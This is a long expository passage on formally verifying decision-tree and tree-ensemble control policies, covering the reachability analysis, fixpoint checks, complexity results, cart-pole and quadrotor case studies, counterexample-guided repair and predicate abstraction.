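The start set contains all states with x and v between 0 and 0.4. They all pass the test x ≤ 1, so the set stays whole in the first cycle and the cart accelerates to the right. After one second, x lies between 0.5 and 1.3 and v between 1.0 and 1.4. The set is now a slanted parallelogram, because carts that started faster have travelled further.

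In the second cycle, the parallelogram of states crosses the threshold x = 1. The algorithm encloses it in a box with twice its area and cuts the box at x = 1. The right-hand piece includes the state x = 1.3, v = 1.0, which no cart reaches because every cart beyond x = 1 is moving faster than 1.1 metres per second.

The left-hand piece goes to the first leaf and accelerates. The right-hand piece continues to the test v ≤ 0.2. All its velocities are above 0.2, so it stays whole and goes to the braking leaf, and the algorithm can ignore the coasting leaf. A second later the two pieces are far apart:

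| Piece | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand, accelerating | 2.0 to 2.9 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Right-hand, braking | 1.5 to 2.2 | 0 to 0.4 |

In the third cycle the braking piece crosses v = 0.2 and splits again, which makes three pieces.

Two carts that were almost at the same point, on either side of x = 1, now differ in speed by about 2 metres per second. Schilling (2023), in *Verification of AI-controlled systems*, contrasts this with the usual difficulty of neural controllers. A network typically has infinitely many possible outputs but gives similar ones for similar states, whereas a tree has only a few actions but can jump from one to another at a threshold.

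Most of the method's error comes from wrapping sets of states in boxes and cutting those boxes. Boxes are used because they can be cut just by comparing numbers, whereas an exact cut through a curved set is hard to represent. However, spurious states accumulate with each split. Other shapes also have drawbacks. For example, König and colleagues note that zonotopes, which can be slanted, do not split exactly at a threshold.

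The algorithm can skip a cut if all the leaves that a set reaches have the same action, but this does not always prevent splitting. In a tree from Schilling's talk, the action is −1 when x₁ and x₂ are both negative or both positive, and +1 when their signs differ. A box around the origin splits into four pieces. The two pieces for each action touch only at a corner, so they do not form a single box, and the algorithm has to follow all four.

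### Extending a result to unlimited time

So far the proof holds only up to a time limit. The algorithm can remove the limit if it reaches a fixpoint, where no new states appear. If a piece at the start of a cycle lies entirely inside the pieces from earlier cycles, the algorithm can drop it, having already followed those pieces. If the algorithm can drop every piece still on the list, the sets computed so far contain every state the closed loop will ever reach. The toy Pong proof also relied on the system returning to a known set of states, but Bastani and colleagues chose that set in advance.

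The comparison is valid only at moments when the tree makes a decision. Between decisions, two runs can pass through the same state and then continue differently, because each is carrying out the action it received earlier. The dynamics must also stay the same over time, which excludes the quadrotor because its planned path changes direction during the flight.

Checking whether one Taylor model lies inside a union of others is difficult, but the same check is easy for boxes. Schilling and colleagues therefore look for a fixpoint only after a split, when the pieces are already boxes.

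### How large the problem can become

A tree with ℓ leaves can split a set into at most ℓ pieces per cycle, so there may be up to ℓᵏ pieces after k cycles. The quadrotor's tree has 177 nodes, 89 of them leaves, and runs for 30 cycles, so the bound is about 3 × 10⁵⁸. The real number must have been far smaller, since the check finished within minutes. Schilling and colleagues found that the size of a tree matters less than how often the reachable states straddle one of its thresholds.

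They also prove that the problem is hard in principle, even with the simplest dynamics, ẋ = u, in which the action alone sets the rate of change. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Without a time limit, it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

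The proof shows that a tree can simulate a computer. One state variable stands for each memory cell, one for the computer's internal state and one for the position at which it reads and writes. The tree's tests check the internal state, the position and the symbol at that position, and the resulting leaf makes the required changes. For example, if the rule is to replace a 1 with a 0, switch from internal state 0 to state 2 and move one cell to the right, the action subtracts 1 from the cell's variable, adds 2 to the internal state and adds 1 to the position. Deciding whether the closed loop reaches its goal is therefore the same as deciding whether the computer accepts its input.

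Over unlimited time, no verifier can handle every tree, even with only three variables. Two variables can serve as counters while the third records the current line of a program. A verifier that handled every such tree could therefore decide whether any given program of this kind ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

These are worst-case results, so little follows from them about any particular tree. Undecidability means that no verifier can settle every case, but a proof over unlimited time is still possible in individual cases, such as cart-pole below. PSPACE-completeness means that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE, which few researchers believe but nobody has disproved. The hard cases in the proof also run for a number of cycles that grows exponentially with the number of memory cells, so the theorem does not show that a check over 30 cycles must be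 slow.

Real machines, however, rarely have such simple dynamics. For nonlinear equations, reachability is undecidable in general, even if the action never changes, so any sound verifier for such systems must be incomplete.

### The quadrotor

The quadrotor has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The tree chooses the pitch θ, the roll φ and the thrust α, which determine the accelerations:

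v̇ₓ = g·tan θ, v̇_y = −g·tan φ, v̇_z = α − g

Each of the three controls has two possible values, so there are eight actions. During an action, all three accelerations are constant, so each coordinate is a quadratic polynomial in time. The motion is therefore easy to compute exactly, and the difficulty comes from the tree's decisions.

Schilling and colleagues trained the tree on 500 recorded decisions of a neural controller. They proved that it keeps the quadrotor inside the corridor and brings it to the goal after 30 control periods of 0.2 seconds, or six seconds of flight. In the start set, the two horizontal coordinates vary between −0.05 and 0.05, while the height and all three velocities are exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover a quadrotor that is already drifting slightly at the start.

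The neural controller, which has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, came from *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018). *Verisig* had verified it from the same square, dividing the square into 16 parts to keep the over-approximation small enough. Each part took between 10 and 59 minutes to verify, for a total of about seven and a half hours. Verifying the tree took 84 seconds for the whole square at once.

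Only part of this difference is due to the tree. The network also switches between eight fixed actions, so its verifier has to follow many possible sequences too. Network verifiers have since become much faster. In *POLAR-Express* (2023), a newer tool verifies the same network from one of the 16 parts in 13.1 seconds, compared with 1,837 seconds for Ivanov and colleagues' tool. At that rate, all 16 parts would take about three and a half minutes, which is still longer than 84 seconds, though the measurements come from different computers.

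### Three classic tasks

For the other tasks, Schilling and colleagues used VIPER to extract trees from neural teachers and removed redundant nodes by hand.

| System | Nodes in tree | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | Stays in the corridor and reaches its end | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | Pole stays within its angle limit, for unlimited time | 15 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | Free end reaches the goal height | 101 s |
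| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | Free end reaches the goal height | 113 s |
| Mountain-car | 9 | Car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s |

These times are averages over ten runs, from a table in the paper. The paper's text gives different times for the quadrotor (6.5 minutes), cart-pole (40 seconds) and mountain-car (16 seconds), but almost the same times for acrobot. The appendix gives no run times for the method, but Schilling's talk repeats the table's figures, which is a reason to prefer them.

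A possible explanation is that the software is written in Julia, which compiles a program when it first runs. According to the instructions in VeriXAI's *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, the paper's code repository, each verification runs twice for this reason. The text may report first runs, but five extra minutes for the quadrotor would be a long time to spend compiling.

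**Cart-pole.** The tree pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and pushes right otherwise. The start set is the union of two boxes, the standard start set S₀ and one in which the cart is at rest in the centre, with the pole's angle within 0.025 of zero and its angular velocity within 0.2 of zero.

Schilling and colleagues followed these sets for 25 control periods, or half a second, and the fixpoint check extended the result to unlimited time. The pole never leans further than 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees). The main text gives this limit in degrees, but the unit must be radians, since the start angles already reach 0.05 radians.

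This is a much stronger result about the pole than Bastani and colleagues' ten-step result, but it doesn't show that the cart stays on the track. The fixpoint covers only the angle and the angular velocity. The tree never tests the cart's position, and even a small persistent lean makes the cart drift. If the pole leans 0.01 radians to one side on average, the cart has to accelerate at about 0.1 units per second squared to stay under it. Starting from rest, it would pass the standard limit of 2.4 units after about seven seconds.

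The printed equations also differ from the usual ones. In the formula for the pole's angular acceleration, the denominator is 2/3 + (5/11)·cos²θ, whereas the standard constants give 2/3 − (1/22)·cos²θ. Near upright, a push gives the pole in the printed model only about 55% of the standard angular acceleration. Schilling's slides contain the same formula. If the code does too, the proof applies to a pole that responds more slowly than the one in the standard task.

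**Acrobot.** An acrobot consists of two linked rods that hang from a fixed point, and the controller must swing the free end up to a given height. The control period is 0.2 time units and the limit is 100 time units. Both trees succeed, but the start set contains only a single state and a square in which each angle varies by 0.001 radians, with both angular velocities at zero. The result is therefore closer to a precise check of two runs than to a guarantee for the whole task.

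**Mountain-car.** A car with a weak engine must first drive up the hill on its left to gain enough momentum for the higher hill on its right. The equations give the next state directly, so this is a discrete-time problem. The car starts at rest at a position between −0.505 and −0.445, an interval 30% as wide as the standard range of −0.6 to −0.4.

Dividing the start set allows a wider result. Ivanov and colleagues split the starting positions from −0.59 to −0.40 into twelve parts and verified a neural controller for a version of the task with continuously adjustable force. They required the car to reach the top with a reward of at least 90. Their proof failed for starting positions between −0.60 and −0.59, where they then found a real counterexample, a car that starts at −0.60 and earns only 88.

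### Where the method stopped

A machine that moves continuously and switches between fixed actions is a hybrid system, and general tools for verifying such systems already existed. Schilling and colleagues translated their tasks into the required form and ran JuliaReach, a tool that also uses Taylor models. On each task, it stalled the first time it had to split a set. On cart-pole, it completed four of the 25 periods in 22 seconds, then reported numerical instability in the fifth and got no further.

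The translation discarded the structure of the tree. A general tool has to consider every possible switch between actions, while the specialised algorithm follows only the branches that a set can take. The comparison is good evidence for using the tree's structure, although it covers only one general tool and one encoding of the problem.

Like the box method, the specialised algorithm cannot prove a tree unsafe. A reviewer suggested a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the controller must first swing it up. Schilling and colleagues could not verify this version in a preliminary attempt. They also acknowledge that the tasks they did verify are simple enough to control without a decision tree.

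## Proving more steps of cart-pole and repairing the tree

When a proof fails, the engineer still needs a safe controller. Bastani and colleagues could remove the failure they found in toy Pong by making the paddle slightly longer, but this changes the game, not the controller. Another option is to train a new tree and hope that it passes. König and colleagues developed VESPA ("Verifiable Symbolic Policy Adaptation"), which keeps the tree and trains it further on the situations where the proof failed. They tested it on cart-pole and mountain-car.

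Their trees come from *SYMPOL* (2024), a method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. It uses policy gradients, which change a policy's parameters in small steps that make well-rewarded actions more likely. A tree's parameters determine the variable and threshold of each test and the action in each leaf. SYMPOL can therefore continue training a finished tree, whereas CART, the algorithm VIPER uses, builds a new tree each time.

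### Boxes and zonotopes

Like Schilling and colleagues' algorithm, VESPA's verifier follows sets of states through the tree, but it uses discrete time steps instead of continuous time. A tree's number of verified steps is how many steps pass before any of these sets extends beyond the safe region.

The sets can be boxes or zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and several direction vectors g₁, …, gₘ, and contains all points

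c + z₁g₁ + … + zₘgₘ, with every zᵢ between −1 and 1

If each vector points along a different axis, the zonotope is a box. Slanted vectors give slanted shapes, such as a parallelogram. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre.

Suppose a cart's position x and velocity v both lie between 0 and 1, and the cart coasts for one time unit, so that x becomes x + v. The new states form a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). A zonotope represents it exactly, because a linear step only requires transforming the centre and the vectors that define it. Half of the smallest box around the parallelogram consists of states that no run reaches in this step.

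If the tree now tests whether x ≤ 1, a box splits exactly into two smaller boxes, but the parallelogram splits into two triangles. A triangle isn't symmetric about any point, so it isn't a zonotope, and the verifier has to enclose each triangle in a larger set. Zonotopes therefore lose precision at the tree's tests but represent linear dynamics exactly, while boxes lose precision in the dynamics. Nonlinear terms in the equations need an extra margin with either shape.

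König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole, where the trees often switch between left and right and cut the sets each time. For mountain-car they used zonotopes, because the car's position and velocity depend strongly on each other. They also divided the mountain-car start positions into 16,384 short intervals and verified each separately.

Their cart-pole trees have up to seven levels of tests, so a tree can have up to 128 leaves, and a box can in principle split into 128 pieces at every step. To save memory, the verifier drops duplicates and any set that lies inside another set from the same step, provided both resulted from the same action. This doesn't weaken the proof, because everything that can happen from the smaller set can also happen from the larger one. Unlike Schilling and colleagues' fixpoint check, the verifier doesn't compare sets with those from earlier steps, so it cannot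 extend a proof beyond its horizon.

### Six trees with nearly perfect returns

König and colleagues first examined how well a tree's return predicts its safety. They extracted 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and trained 32 with SYMPOL, then chose three of each kind with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. They counted a tree as safe if it kept the pole and the cart within their limits for 200 steps (four seconds) from every state in the standard start set.

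All six trees passed a check over ten steps, the same horizon as Bastani and colleagues' proof. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one tree it could prove safety for only 27.

For two of the six, simulated runs confirmed that the tree fails. For one of these two, it failed from only 12 of 100 million random start states. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly find no such failures. Even if all 12 runs had earned nothing, they would have lowered the average return by only 0.00006 points. The average weights each failure by how often it occurs, so rare failures barely affect it, but a single failing start state violates the safety property.

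The evidence on the other four trees is weaker because the number of verified steps depends on how easy a tree is to verify as well as how safe it is. Even a perfectly safe tree can have few verified steps if its frequent switching creates more boxes than the computer can store. König and colleagues conclude that return does not rank trees by safety, and the confirmed failures support this better than the step counts do. They also tested all 21 VIPER trees, 18 of which had returns below 490. The verifier proved none of the 21 safe for 200 steps, and sampling found real failures in 20.

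In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) found a similar gap for neural controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane. They trained controllers with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. Each controller stayed within the safety limits for 500 steps from at least 99.9% of ten million sampled start states, but the verifier proved none of them safe for more than eight steps from the whole start set. It proved one controller safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the start set, but for only seven steps from all of it. A few difficult start states can therefore keep the proven step count low.

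### False alarms

König and colleagues call a tree "unsafe" as soon as any set extends beyond the safe region, although the violation may be spurious. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) verifies neural controllers in a similar way and calls this outcome "inconclusive", which is more accurate.

On mountain-car, false alarms are rare. For six trees, König and colleagues divided the start positions into 1,024 intervals and simulated 1,024 runs from each. The verifier did not prove that the car always reaches the goal in time for 2,737 combinations of tree and interval. In 98.6% of these, at least one simulated run failed to reach the goal in time.

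On cart-pole they are more common. König and colleagues report that in a single step the calculation typically makes a box at most 0.02% too wide. But they compared each box with the smallest box around the true states, so the figure doesn't count the unreachable corners inside the smallest box. Small errors can also grow. If a box extends slightly too far past a threshold, the verifier cuts off a sliver and gives it a different action, and the sliver then moves away from the states that real runs reach.

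To measure the combined effect, they took the part of the start set that had led to the first reported violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes got past the step where the violation had appeared, so those violations were spurious, although the trees may still fail later. The step counts for cart-pole often understate how long a tree is safe.

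### Using failed proofs as training data

Counterexample-guided repair repeatedly finds violations and removes them. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved that this process always ends for some simple models, such as linear regression, but can go on forever for neural networks if the set of possible inputs is unbounded. They could not settle whether it always ends for networks with bounded inputs, the usual case in practice.

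VESPA comes with no guarantee of success either, and stops after at most 11 rounds on cart-pole and five on mountain-car. A round on cart-pole has four steps:

1. Verify the tree, and record the actions that led to each set. Stop if the proof succeeds.
2. Take the part of each violating set that lies outside the safe region, and trace it back in time by applying the equations of motion in reverse for each recorded action.
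3. Train the tree for another 100,000 simulated steps. Start about half the episodes in the traced-back regions and the rest in the normal start set.
4. Verify the new tree. Keep it if it has at least as many verified steps as the old one. Otherwise discard it and train the old tree again with different random numbers.

Step 2 is necessary because the pole has already fallen when the violation occurs, and it is too late to learn how to prevent the fall. On cart-pole, König and colleagues go back ten steps, or a fifth of a second. On mountain-car, the violation is that the car has not reached the goal by step 200. The decisive mistake may have come at the beginning, so they go back to the start position.

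The start states for training come from the distribution

D_mix = (1 − p)·D₀ + (p/k)·(U₁ + … + U_k)

where D₀ is the normal start distribution, Uᵢ picks a random state from the i-th of the k traced-back regions, and p is 0.5. Each region has the same chance of being picked, however small it is. The tree therefore gets as much practice in a region that random starts would almost never hit as in a large one. The normal starts help to keep it from forgetting what it already does well.

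A spurious violation can waste training time on a situation that never occurs, but it cannot lead to a false proof, because the verifier checks every new tree from the beginning.

### What the counterexamples added

König and colleagues compared VESPA with a baseline that runs the same loop with p = 0, so every training episode starts from the normal start set. The baseline still uses the verifier to select which trees to keep.

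| | Before | VESPA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average return (at most 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Cart-pole: runs that ended when memory ran out | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mountain-car: runs that ended with a full proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain-car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

No cart-pole run reached a proof for all 200 steps. The clearest benefit of the counterexamples was speed. VESPA averaged at least 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, while the baseline needed ten rounds to reach that level. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 matched pairs of runs and behind in five.

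The final figures are harder to compare because a run ends when the verifier runs out of memory, and the tree's step count is then only a lower bound. This happened to most VESPA runs, so the true final gap may be larger than the measured 7.5 steps. VESPA finished ahead in 14 pairs and behind in two, and the other 32 were tied or impossible to rank.

About three quarters of VESPA's measured improvement also appeared in the baseline. Further training helps by itself, and so does a rule that rejects any tree with fewer verified steps than the previous one.

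The 48 runs come from only 12 original trees, so they are not independent. König and colleagues used each tree in full and in a pruned version that behaves the same way, and trained each version twice. They also left out 13 trees whose first verification ran out of memory before finding a violation, so the starting average of 63.8 steps isn't typical of *SYMPOL* trees.

The repair extended the proof from about 1.3 to 1.9 seconds, but the fall in return is a serious drawback. Return in cart-pole counts the steps before a failure, so an average of 423 means that the repaired trees failed more often later in the ten-second episode than the original trees did. The median return was still 492, so most of the drop came from a minority of runs.

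König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the additional training stopped each episode at step 200. A tree that slowly drives the cart off the track by step 300 would lose no reward there. But the baseline had the same cut-off and its return fell only to 477, so the counterexamples probably contributed. Episodes that start in the middle of a run are even shorter and leave less time for practice from normal starts.

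A longer proof does not always mean a lower return. In lane following, Wu and colleagues trained a neural controller with a proof for 80 steps, and its average return was 214, compared with up to 383 for controllers from other methods. But when a vehicle had to avoid obstacles that moved, their controller had both the longest proof and the highest return.

In this version of mountain-car, the controller can adjust the engine's force continuously. Before the repair, the verifier could prove that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from an average of 55.7% of the start intervals. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a tree with a proof for the whole standard range of start positions, from −0.6 to −0.4. Schilling and colleagues' proof for the version with three fixed actions covered 30% of this range, and Ivanov and colleagues' proof for a neural controller covered 95%.

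The advantage over the baseline is less certain here. Both methods succeeded in 42 of the 60 pairs, only VESPA in 11 and only the baseline in four. Even with independent pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the counterexamples made no difference. The pairs are not independent, because the runs come from only six trees.

The baseline may have done well because failures were common at first. Since 44% of the intervals had no proof, random starts landed in one of them almost half the time. Counterexamples help more when failures are too rare for random starts to find.

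### How an earlier proof reached unlimited time

König and colleagues write that their cart-pole proofs reach about nine times further than earlier work, by which they mean ten-step proofs such as Bastani and colleagues'. Yet in 2023 Schilling and colleagues had already proved that a decision tree keeps the pole up for unlimited time. The two results are compatible because they concern different trees and different properties:

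| | Schilling and colleagues | König and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Two tests, on the pole's angle and angular velocity | Up to seven levels of tests, on any of the four variables |
| Start set | Standard set, plus a box with angular velocities up to 0.2 | Standard set |
| Dynamics | Continuous motion, one decision every 0.02 seconds | Separate steps of 0.02 seconds |
| Safety property | Pole within 0.06 radians | Pole within 0.2094 radians and cart within 2.4 units |
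| Steps computed | 25 | 63.8 on average before the repair, at least 92.7 after it |
| Horizon of the proof | Unlimited | Same as the steps computed |

The 2023 proof covers a longer horizon mainly because its safety property ignores the cart's position. Schilling and colleagues computed only 25 steps, fewer than VESPA's verifier usually completes, but their fixpoint check had to succeed only for the pole's angle and angular velocity, the two variables that the tree tests. The start set and the angle limit do not explain the longer horizon, since both made the 2023 proof harder.

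Bacci and colleagues used the same idea for a car that follows another on a straight road. When their sets included the cars' positions on the road, the sets never repeated, because both cars kept moving forward. When they tracked the distance between the cars instead of their positions, the sets repeated and the proof held for unlimited time. This did not weaken the guarantee, because a crash depends only on the distance. In cart-pole, however, leaving the track counts as a failure, so ignoring the cart's position gives a weaker guarantee.

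The 2023 limit on the pole's angle does not guarantee that the cart stays on the track. With a constant lean of 0.06 radians, the most the limit allows, a cart that starts from rest in the centre would leave the track after just under three seconds, within the 200 steps VESPA's property covers. Nobody has shown that the 2023 tree lets this happen, but the proof does not rule it out.

The 2023 tree is also much smaller, which means fewer splits, and Schilling and colleagues' Taylor models lose less information between splits than boxes do. But a small tree isn't necessarily safe. Six of König and colleagues' VIPER trees had at most four leaves, compared with three in the 2023 tree, and at least five of the six actually fail within 200 steps. If they fail because the cart leaves the track, they might still satisfy the 2023 property.

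The equations may also differ, since the pole in the printed 2023 model responds more weakly to a push than in the standard task. For a direct comparison, either group could run the 2023 tree through VESPA's verifier with the standard equations and the limit on the cart's position, but neither reports having done so.

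## Verifying sums of many trees in logistics and robot navigation

The proofs so far concerned single trees. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees and often predicts better than one tree. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues developed the first verification method designed for such policies in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). They distilled neural policies for logistics problems and a wheeled robot into ensembles of 5 to 30 trees, and proved many of the ensembles safe for runs of any length.

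### How an ensemble chooses an action

In an ensemble, each leaf holds a score for every action. The ensemble finds the state's leaf in each tree, adds up each action's scores, and picks the action with the highest total. Jain and colleagues used two standard training methods, random forests, which train each tree independently on a random part of the data, and gradient boosting, which trains the trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors of the sum so far.

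Suppose a robot is d cells from a wall and can either move one cell forward or stay where it is. Tree A tests whether d is below 3, and tree B tests whether d is below 2:

| Distance d | Tree A: forward, stay | Tree B: forward, stay | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | Forward |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Stay |
| 3 or more | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | Forward |

Tree A alone would always stop the robot in time, but directly in front of the wall Tree B's output outweighs Tree A's, so the ensemble drives the robot forward and it crashes.

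### Why a sum is harder to analyse

A single tree has one action per leaf region. An ensemble's action is guaranteed to be constant only within an overlap of leaf regions, one from each tree, and the number of overlaps can multiply with each added tree. Twenty trees with one test each have 40 leaves, but they divide the state space into more than a million regions if each tests a different variable. If they all test the same variable, there are at most 21 regions, because most combinations of leaves contradict each other. In the robot example, only three of the four combinations exist, because no distance is both below 2 and at least 3.

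Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, measured this effect with VoTE, a tool that goes through the combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and skips contradictory ones. B trees of depth d have up to 2^(d·B) combinations. They checked properties of single predictions, not of closed loops.

One of the ensembles predicted from six inputs whether two vehicles would collide. For random forests of depth 10, checking local robustness at 3,000 test cases took 56 seconds with 20 trees and 286 seconds with 25. The slowest check, on a forest with 25 trees of depth 20 trained on noisy data, took almost 15 hours.

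The number of inputs mattered even more. In another ensemble, which recognised handwritten digits from 784 pixels, the trees rarely tested the same pixels, so few combinations were contradictory. VoTE could list all the combinations for four trees of depth 10, but with five trees it hadn't finished after 72 hours, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped it. It could check the robustness of much larger ensembles when they let only a 5 × 5 pixel window vary at a time.

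### Grouping states by the conditions they meet

In a closed loop, the ensemble makes a new decision at every step, so a formula for a ten-step run needs ten copies of it. Policy predicate abstraction avoids this by asking about one step at a time. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced it for neural policies in 2022. A predicate is a condition that a state either meets or does not. The method has four steps:

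1. Choose some conditions, and put all states that meet exactly the same ones into one group.
2. For each action and each pair of groups G and G′, ask a solver whether G contains a state in which the policy picks that action and from which the action can lead into G′. If so, draw an arrow from G to G′.
3. Search the resulting graph for a path from a start state's group to an unsafe state's group. Paths end at the goal, because runs do. If there is no unsafe path, the policy is safe.
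4. If there is one, check whether any real run follows it. If so, that run is a counterexample. Otherwise the path is spurious, so add conditions that break it and return to step 2.

Suppose the robot starts between 5 and 10 cells from the wall, and the conditions are "d is at least 5" and "d is 0". No state meets both, which leaves three groups:

| Group | Distances | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 5 to 10 | Far, Near |
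| Near | 1 to 4 | Near, Crashed |
| Crashed | 0 | – |

The ensemble drives forward at a distance of 1, so the graph has an arrow from Near to Crashed, which creates an unsafe path, Far → Near → Crashed. No real run follows this path, because the robot enters Near at distance 4 and its next move takes it to 3.

To break the path, the method can add the condition "d is at least 2", which splits Near into Middle (2 to 4) and Adjacent (1). The robot could only go from Middle to Adjacent by moving forward from distance 2, but the ensemble keeps it in place there. No arrow leads from Far or Middle to Adjacent or Crashed, so the robot never hits the wall. The ensemble is still faulty at distance 1, but no run from the allowed start states reaches that distance.

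This proof holds for runs of any length, even if the robot remains in Middle forever, because every real run follows the arrows and the search has already followed all of them. With n conditions there are at most 2ⁿ groups, so the graph is finite even if there are infinitely many states. Schilling and colleagues' method covers unlimited time only if it finds a fixpoint.

It is hard to find conditions that are precise enough without creating too many groups. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. They had to handle paths that are spurious because the moves don't fit together, as in the example, and paths whose moves fit together only in states where the policy would pick a different action. They also showed that the method doesn't need a solver call for the whole path, which would bring back the long formula.

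### Turning constraints into penalty trees

For the questions in step 2, Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, which Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced. Given a box of inputs and a target action, Veritas looks for the input x that maximises

score of the target action at x − highest score of any other action at x

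If the maximum is positive, the policy picks the target action somewhere in the box. Veritas starts with the whole box and narrows it until it overlaps only one leaf of each tree, which fixes every score. A heuristic directs the search towards promising leaves, so Veritas does not have to list every combination of leaves as VoTE does.

Earlier tools handled only two classes, so they split a choice among several into a series of "this one or any other" questions. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) showed in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that this can give wrong answers, and they extended the approach to more than two classes. Verifying a policy with more than two actions requires this extension.

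Veritas accepts only limits on single variables. The question about two groups also involves the next state, and the rule for moving forward, d′ = d − 1, links two variables. Jain and colleagues' solution is to add trees that penalise every violation of the rule. The penalty is

δ = lowest possible total score − highest possible total score

In the robot example, the lowest total is 0. Adding the best leaf of each tree, without checking whether the leaves overlap, gives a highest total of 3, so δ is −3. The pair d = 4, d′ = 0 violates the rule. A new tree tests for this pair and subtracts 3 from the score for "forward", which falls from 1 to −2. This is below the score of 0 for "stay", so Veritas cannot use this impossible jump as evidence that the robot crashes.

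With distances from 0 to 10 there are 121 pairs, of which ten satisfy the rule, so this one constraint needs 111 penalty trees. The number grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, but the constraints in these problems usually involve only a few. Real-valued variables have infinitely many violating pairs, so Jain and colleagues divide each variable's range at the thresholds in the ensemble and penalise the combinations of intervals in which no point satisfies the constraint. They prove that both encodings are exact, so the penalty trees add no spurious arrows.

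They use the same trick to keep the policy from choosing impossible actions, such as unloading a package that is not on the truck. This "applicability filter" penalises each action in the states where it is impossible. Without the filter, a policy that picks an impossible action gets stuck.

### The four problems

Blocksworld is a classic planning exercise in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks. In one version, the policy also receives information about the cost of actions.

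In **Transport**, a truck delivers packages. The existing neural policies never reached the goal, and Jain and colleagues could not train a better one by reinforcement learning. They wrote a policy by hand, trained a network to imitate it, and then trained the ensembles to imitate the network. They also made an easier version of the task in which the policy also receives the number of packages to the left of the truck.

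**Beluga** is based on a logistics problem at Airbus. Parts arrive by transport plane in one order, and the factory requests them in another, so some have to wait on racks. A state is unsafe if every rack is full. The model does not specify which part the factory will request next, and a proof covers every possibility, however unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) has since extended the method to probabilities for neural policies.

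Turtlebot is a small research robot that can move forward, turn left or turn right, and measures distances with lidar. An earlier project had checked only whether its neural controllers would drive the robot into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues asked whether the robot ever hits a wall that is initially K steps away. The lidar readings change nonlinearly as the robot moves, so the model over-approximates them, and a reported counterexample may be spurious.

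For the first three problems, they recorded the teacher's decisions in runs from 5,000 random start states and trained ensembles with different numbers and depths of trees. They kept the random forest and the boosted ensemble with the highest reward in runs from 10,000 other start states, and discarded any that had already failed, so the verifier received only policies that appeared safe in simulation.

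### Results against networks and general solvers

Each verification could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In almost all cases, the ensembles' fidelity was close to 1.00, and they matched their teachers' reward and reached the goal as often. Only Beluga was sometimes hard to imitate.

The ensembles were faster to verify than their neural teachers, often by orders of magnitude, except for a boosted ensemble for Transport without the applicability filter. Some ensembles took seconds to verify when verification of their teacher had not finished after 12 hours.

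Jain and colleagues also replaced Veritas with two general-purpose solvers: Z3, which Bastani and colleagues had used for Pong, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Gurobi was about as fast as Veritas on the smallest Blocksworld problems, but Veritas was at least ten times as fast in every other comparison. This shows the value of a specialised solver more directly than the comparison with networks does, because the policies and the rest of the method stayed the same.

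The results against nuXmv, a general verification program that offers several algorithms, were mixed. Its predicate abstraction ran out of memory on every problem. Its other algorithms were slower than Jain and colleagues' method on Blocksworld and mostly slower on Transport, but about equally fast on Beluga and the easier version of Transport. With the applicability filter on, some were faster on these last two. On Turtlebot, all of nuXmv's algorithms ran out of time or memory.

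In the Turtlebot experiments, one of the two neural teachers was unsafe, but both ensembles distilled from it were safe because they turned at the last step instead of driving into the wall. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. The reverse happened in toy Pong, where distillation introduced a fault.

### Exact search with decision diagrams

*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) verifies the same ensembles but stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams instead of grouping states by conditions. Each diagram tests individual bits of a state and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set", and paths that continue identically share their nodes. This can save a lot of space. For example, the set of even numbers from 0 to 1,023 has 512 members, but its diagram needs only one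 test, on the last bit.

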